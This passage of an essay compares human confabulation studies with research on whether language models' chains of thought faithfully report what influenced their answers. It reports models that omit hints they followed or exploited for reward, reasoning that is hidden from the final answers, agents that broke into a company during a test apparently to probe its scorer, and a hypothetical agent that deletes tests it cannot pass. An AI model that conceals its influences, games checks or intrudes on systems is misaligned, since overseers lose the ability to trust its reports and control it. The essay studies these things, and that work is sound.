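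These results do not contradict the stockings experiment. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order in which the two homes appeared, and asked only about the nine features in the table. A participant could have reported all nine weights perfectly and still leaned towards whichever home was on the right. The evidence suggests that people are fairly good at saying how much each consideration they weighed mattered to them, and bad at detecting influences they never considered. If the woman thought about both the clouds and the loan, she can probably say which counted for more. She is less likely to know that she would have left the umbrella behind if it hadn't been hanging by the door.

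### Planting a hint for a language model

Most leading language models now write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers give the models extra training to produce this text. It lets a model solve problems that take many steps, because the model uses what it has already written as it continues. A chain of thought looks like the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted most, thinking aloud during a task.

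A model's written reasoning may look misleadingly like a person's. When a person writes out a proof, each line helps to produce the next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites evidence that this need not be true of models. Whether the written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and models have sometimes done better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. Writing out steps can therefore help a model reach an answer even when the model isn't following the argument it has written.

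Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects what led to the answer. Chen and colleagues tested faithfulness in 2025 using a method much like Nisbett and Wilson's.

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint.
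4. Count how often its reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

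In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied the method to twelve models released for anyone to run. He used 498 questions and written hints that always suggested a wrong answer. A hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate was 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, 84.9 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 68.3 for Qwen3.5-27B and 39.7 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

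DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he counted more things as acknowledgement. His own results show that the last of these matters a great deal. He scored every case in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, a program searched for telltale words, and a panel of three other models judged only the cases where it found none.

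| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Labels attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
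| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two figures for the professor are far apart because mentioning something is different from giving it as a reason. A model may write that the professor favours B, set this aside, and then offer an argument from chemistry for choosing B. The word search counts that as an acknowledgement. But if the model would have chosen C without the professor, its argument from chemistry leaves out what changed its answer, much as the shoppers' remarks about quality did. Any single figure for how faithful a model's explanations are therefore depends heavily on what the person counting thinks an honest explanation should include.

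The method may also wrongly count some cases as omissions. Young asked each question without a hint only once. He used the setting that makes a model's answers least variable, but a model might still sometimes change its answer to a hard question by chance, and occasionally the new answer would be the hinted one. In those cases, reasoning that leaves out the hint would be accurate. Asking each question many times, with and without the hint, would show how often this happens.

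Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers to the user. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had recognised. Another possible explanation is that the models were told to select exactly one answer and were not asked what had influenced it. The gap still shows that someone who reads only a model's answer learns much less about how the model reached it.

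Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that researchers usually detect the problem through inconsistent behaviour. For example, someone might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then separately ask whether the second is longer than the first. If the model says yes both times and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of the arguments is bad, and a general tendency to say yes may have caused both answers. The inconsistency makes the written arguments less believable as an account of what caused the answers, but it does not prove that this tendency was the cause.

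A chain of thought can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. If a coding agent writes that it will delete the tests because it cannot pass them, a supervisor has good reason to stop it. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well, because models often leave out what influenced them.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model answered 95 without writing out any steps. One set of internal processes estimated the total, and another worked out the last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught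 in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

This is very like what Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. The model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it and learned separately to produce the right totals, and its training did not require any connection between the two.

But "How did you get that?" can be a request for a justification as well as for a history. Carrying the 1 is an excellent reason to believe that the answer is 95, and a teacher who asked a pupil the same question might want that reply. The schoolbook answer was false only as an account of how the model had reached its answer. In Brandom's terms, the model gave what would entitle someone to the claim. This model could do the sum but misdescribed how it did it, whereas Mancoridis and colleagues' models defined concepts that they could not use.

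To trace a calculation like this, researchers first have to find parts of the model's activity that they can understand. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a common method, in which researchers train a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. In a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest such network had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Many units responded to something recognisable. One responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers increased its activity, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

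### Logging what a system believes and wants

A unit that represents the Golden Gate Bridge does not show what a model believes about the bridge or wants to do with it. As Chalmers points out, if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be something the system believes or something it is trying to bring about.

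Chalmers proposes thought logging, which would use facts about a system's internal workings to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. A simple log for a chess program might record that it has the goal of winning, is 80 per cent confident of winning if it moves its queen to a certain square, therefore adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. He also imagines reason logging, which would record when one attitude played a substantial part in producing another. He expects all this to take decades and thinks people should begin with the most important attitudes, since a system may have infinitely many.

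If a log of reasons worked, we could use it to find out whether the belief about rain or the belief about the loan led to the action, which the neighbour could not tell. But someone would first have to decide what each internal state meant, and that takes as much interpretation as deciding what an alarm call means.

Philosophers usually explain the meaning of an internal state by its causes, its effects, or both. Chalmers thinks neither is likely to be enough alone. Causes and effects can also suggest different meanings. The unit for the Golden Gate Bridge sometimes responds to other bridges, so its causes suggest a broader meaning than its effect on the model's conversation does. Another unit is active when the model is being sycophantic. This could mean that the model has the goal of flattering the user, but a person can flatter people out of habit without ever thinking of flattery. Researchers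 also had Claude itself interpret many of the units, and somebody has to check those interpretations.

Tests of belief inside models have had the same problem. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activity. Millière and Buckner discuss work by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who found that such probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. A probe that had detected the model's belief about whether Paris is in France should also have classified "Paris is not in France" correctly. These probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the training statements, perhaps whether a statement was short, positive and of a kind found in encyclopedias.

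A better test is to alter an internal state and watch what changes. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, which suggests that the researchers had changed something like a belief and not just a phrase. But when they prompted it with "Rome has a tower called", it did not name the Eiffel Tower. Someone has to decide whether a state that works in only one direction is a belief, because further measurement of the circuits will not settle that.

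Chalmers's log of reasons could include causes of an action that are not reasons for it. If the thought of the loan flusters the woman into snatching up the umbrella, that thought plays a substantial part in producing the action. The log would therefore link the two, although the loan is not her reason. To leave out such links, the log's designers would need a full account of acting for a reason, which philosophers still lack.

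For now, investigators must judge motives from much rougher records. OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

### Where people and models differ

In the experiments on both people and models, something changes what an agent does, and the agent's explanation often leaves it out and gives a more respectable reason instead. But the experiments differ in ways that affect what we can conclude from them, so this similarity alone does not show that models confabulate just as people do.

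The first difference is in what the agent leaves out. The position of a pair of stockings is no reason to think it is better made, and the shoppers probably didn't know that position had affected them. A professor's opinion is a good reason to favour an answer, and the model has just read about it. In most cases the model's reasoning also contains words that refer to the opinion. When the model then gives a different argument for the same answer, it has left out a reason it had available, which is more like a student who copies an answer and makes up the working than a shopper with a hidden habit. It is less clear whether the omission is anything like concealment. Young found the lowest rates of acknowledgement for hints that appeal to authority or consistency, which are influences people are often reluctant to admit. But a model could have learned this pattern from text by people who were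 embarrassed, without having anything corresponding to embarrassment itself.

Researchers also have better evidence about what causes a model's answers than about what causes a person's choices. They can give the same model the same question a thousand times, with and without the hint, and it will remember none of the earlier trials. This lets them measure how much the hint changed the chance of a particular answer to that question. They can't repeat a shopper's choice in this way, because the shopper would remember the first one, so they usually have to infer what caused one person's choice from what a group did.

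The studies of models lack a comparison that makes Morris and colleagues' results informative. Participants in Morris and colleagues' study knew more about their own choices than observers who had seen every one of those choices. Young's figures do not show whether a model explains itself any better than a second model would after reading the same question, hint and answer. If the second model did equally well, the first model's explanations might be accurate, but they would be no better than a well-informed observer's guesses.

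A count of acknowledged hints also fails to show how often a model cites a hint that had no effect. It includes only the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that cited every hint as a cause would get a perfect score, even though its reports would not distinguish the hints that mattered from those that didn't. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar problem in their word-pair experiment. When they asked students directly whether the words had influenced them, about a third said yes, but for one of the target words, more than twice as many students claimed an influence as could have been influenced. Training a model to mention hints might produce the same result. To find out, developers would also have to measure how often the model cited a hint that had made no difference.
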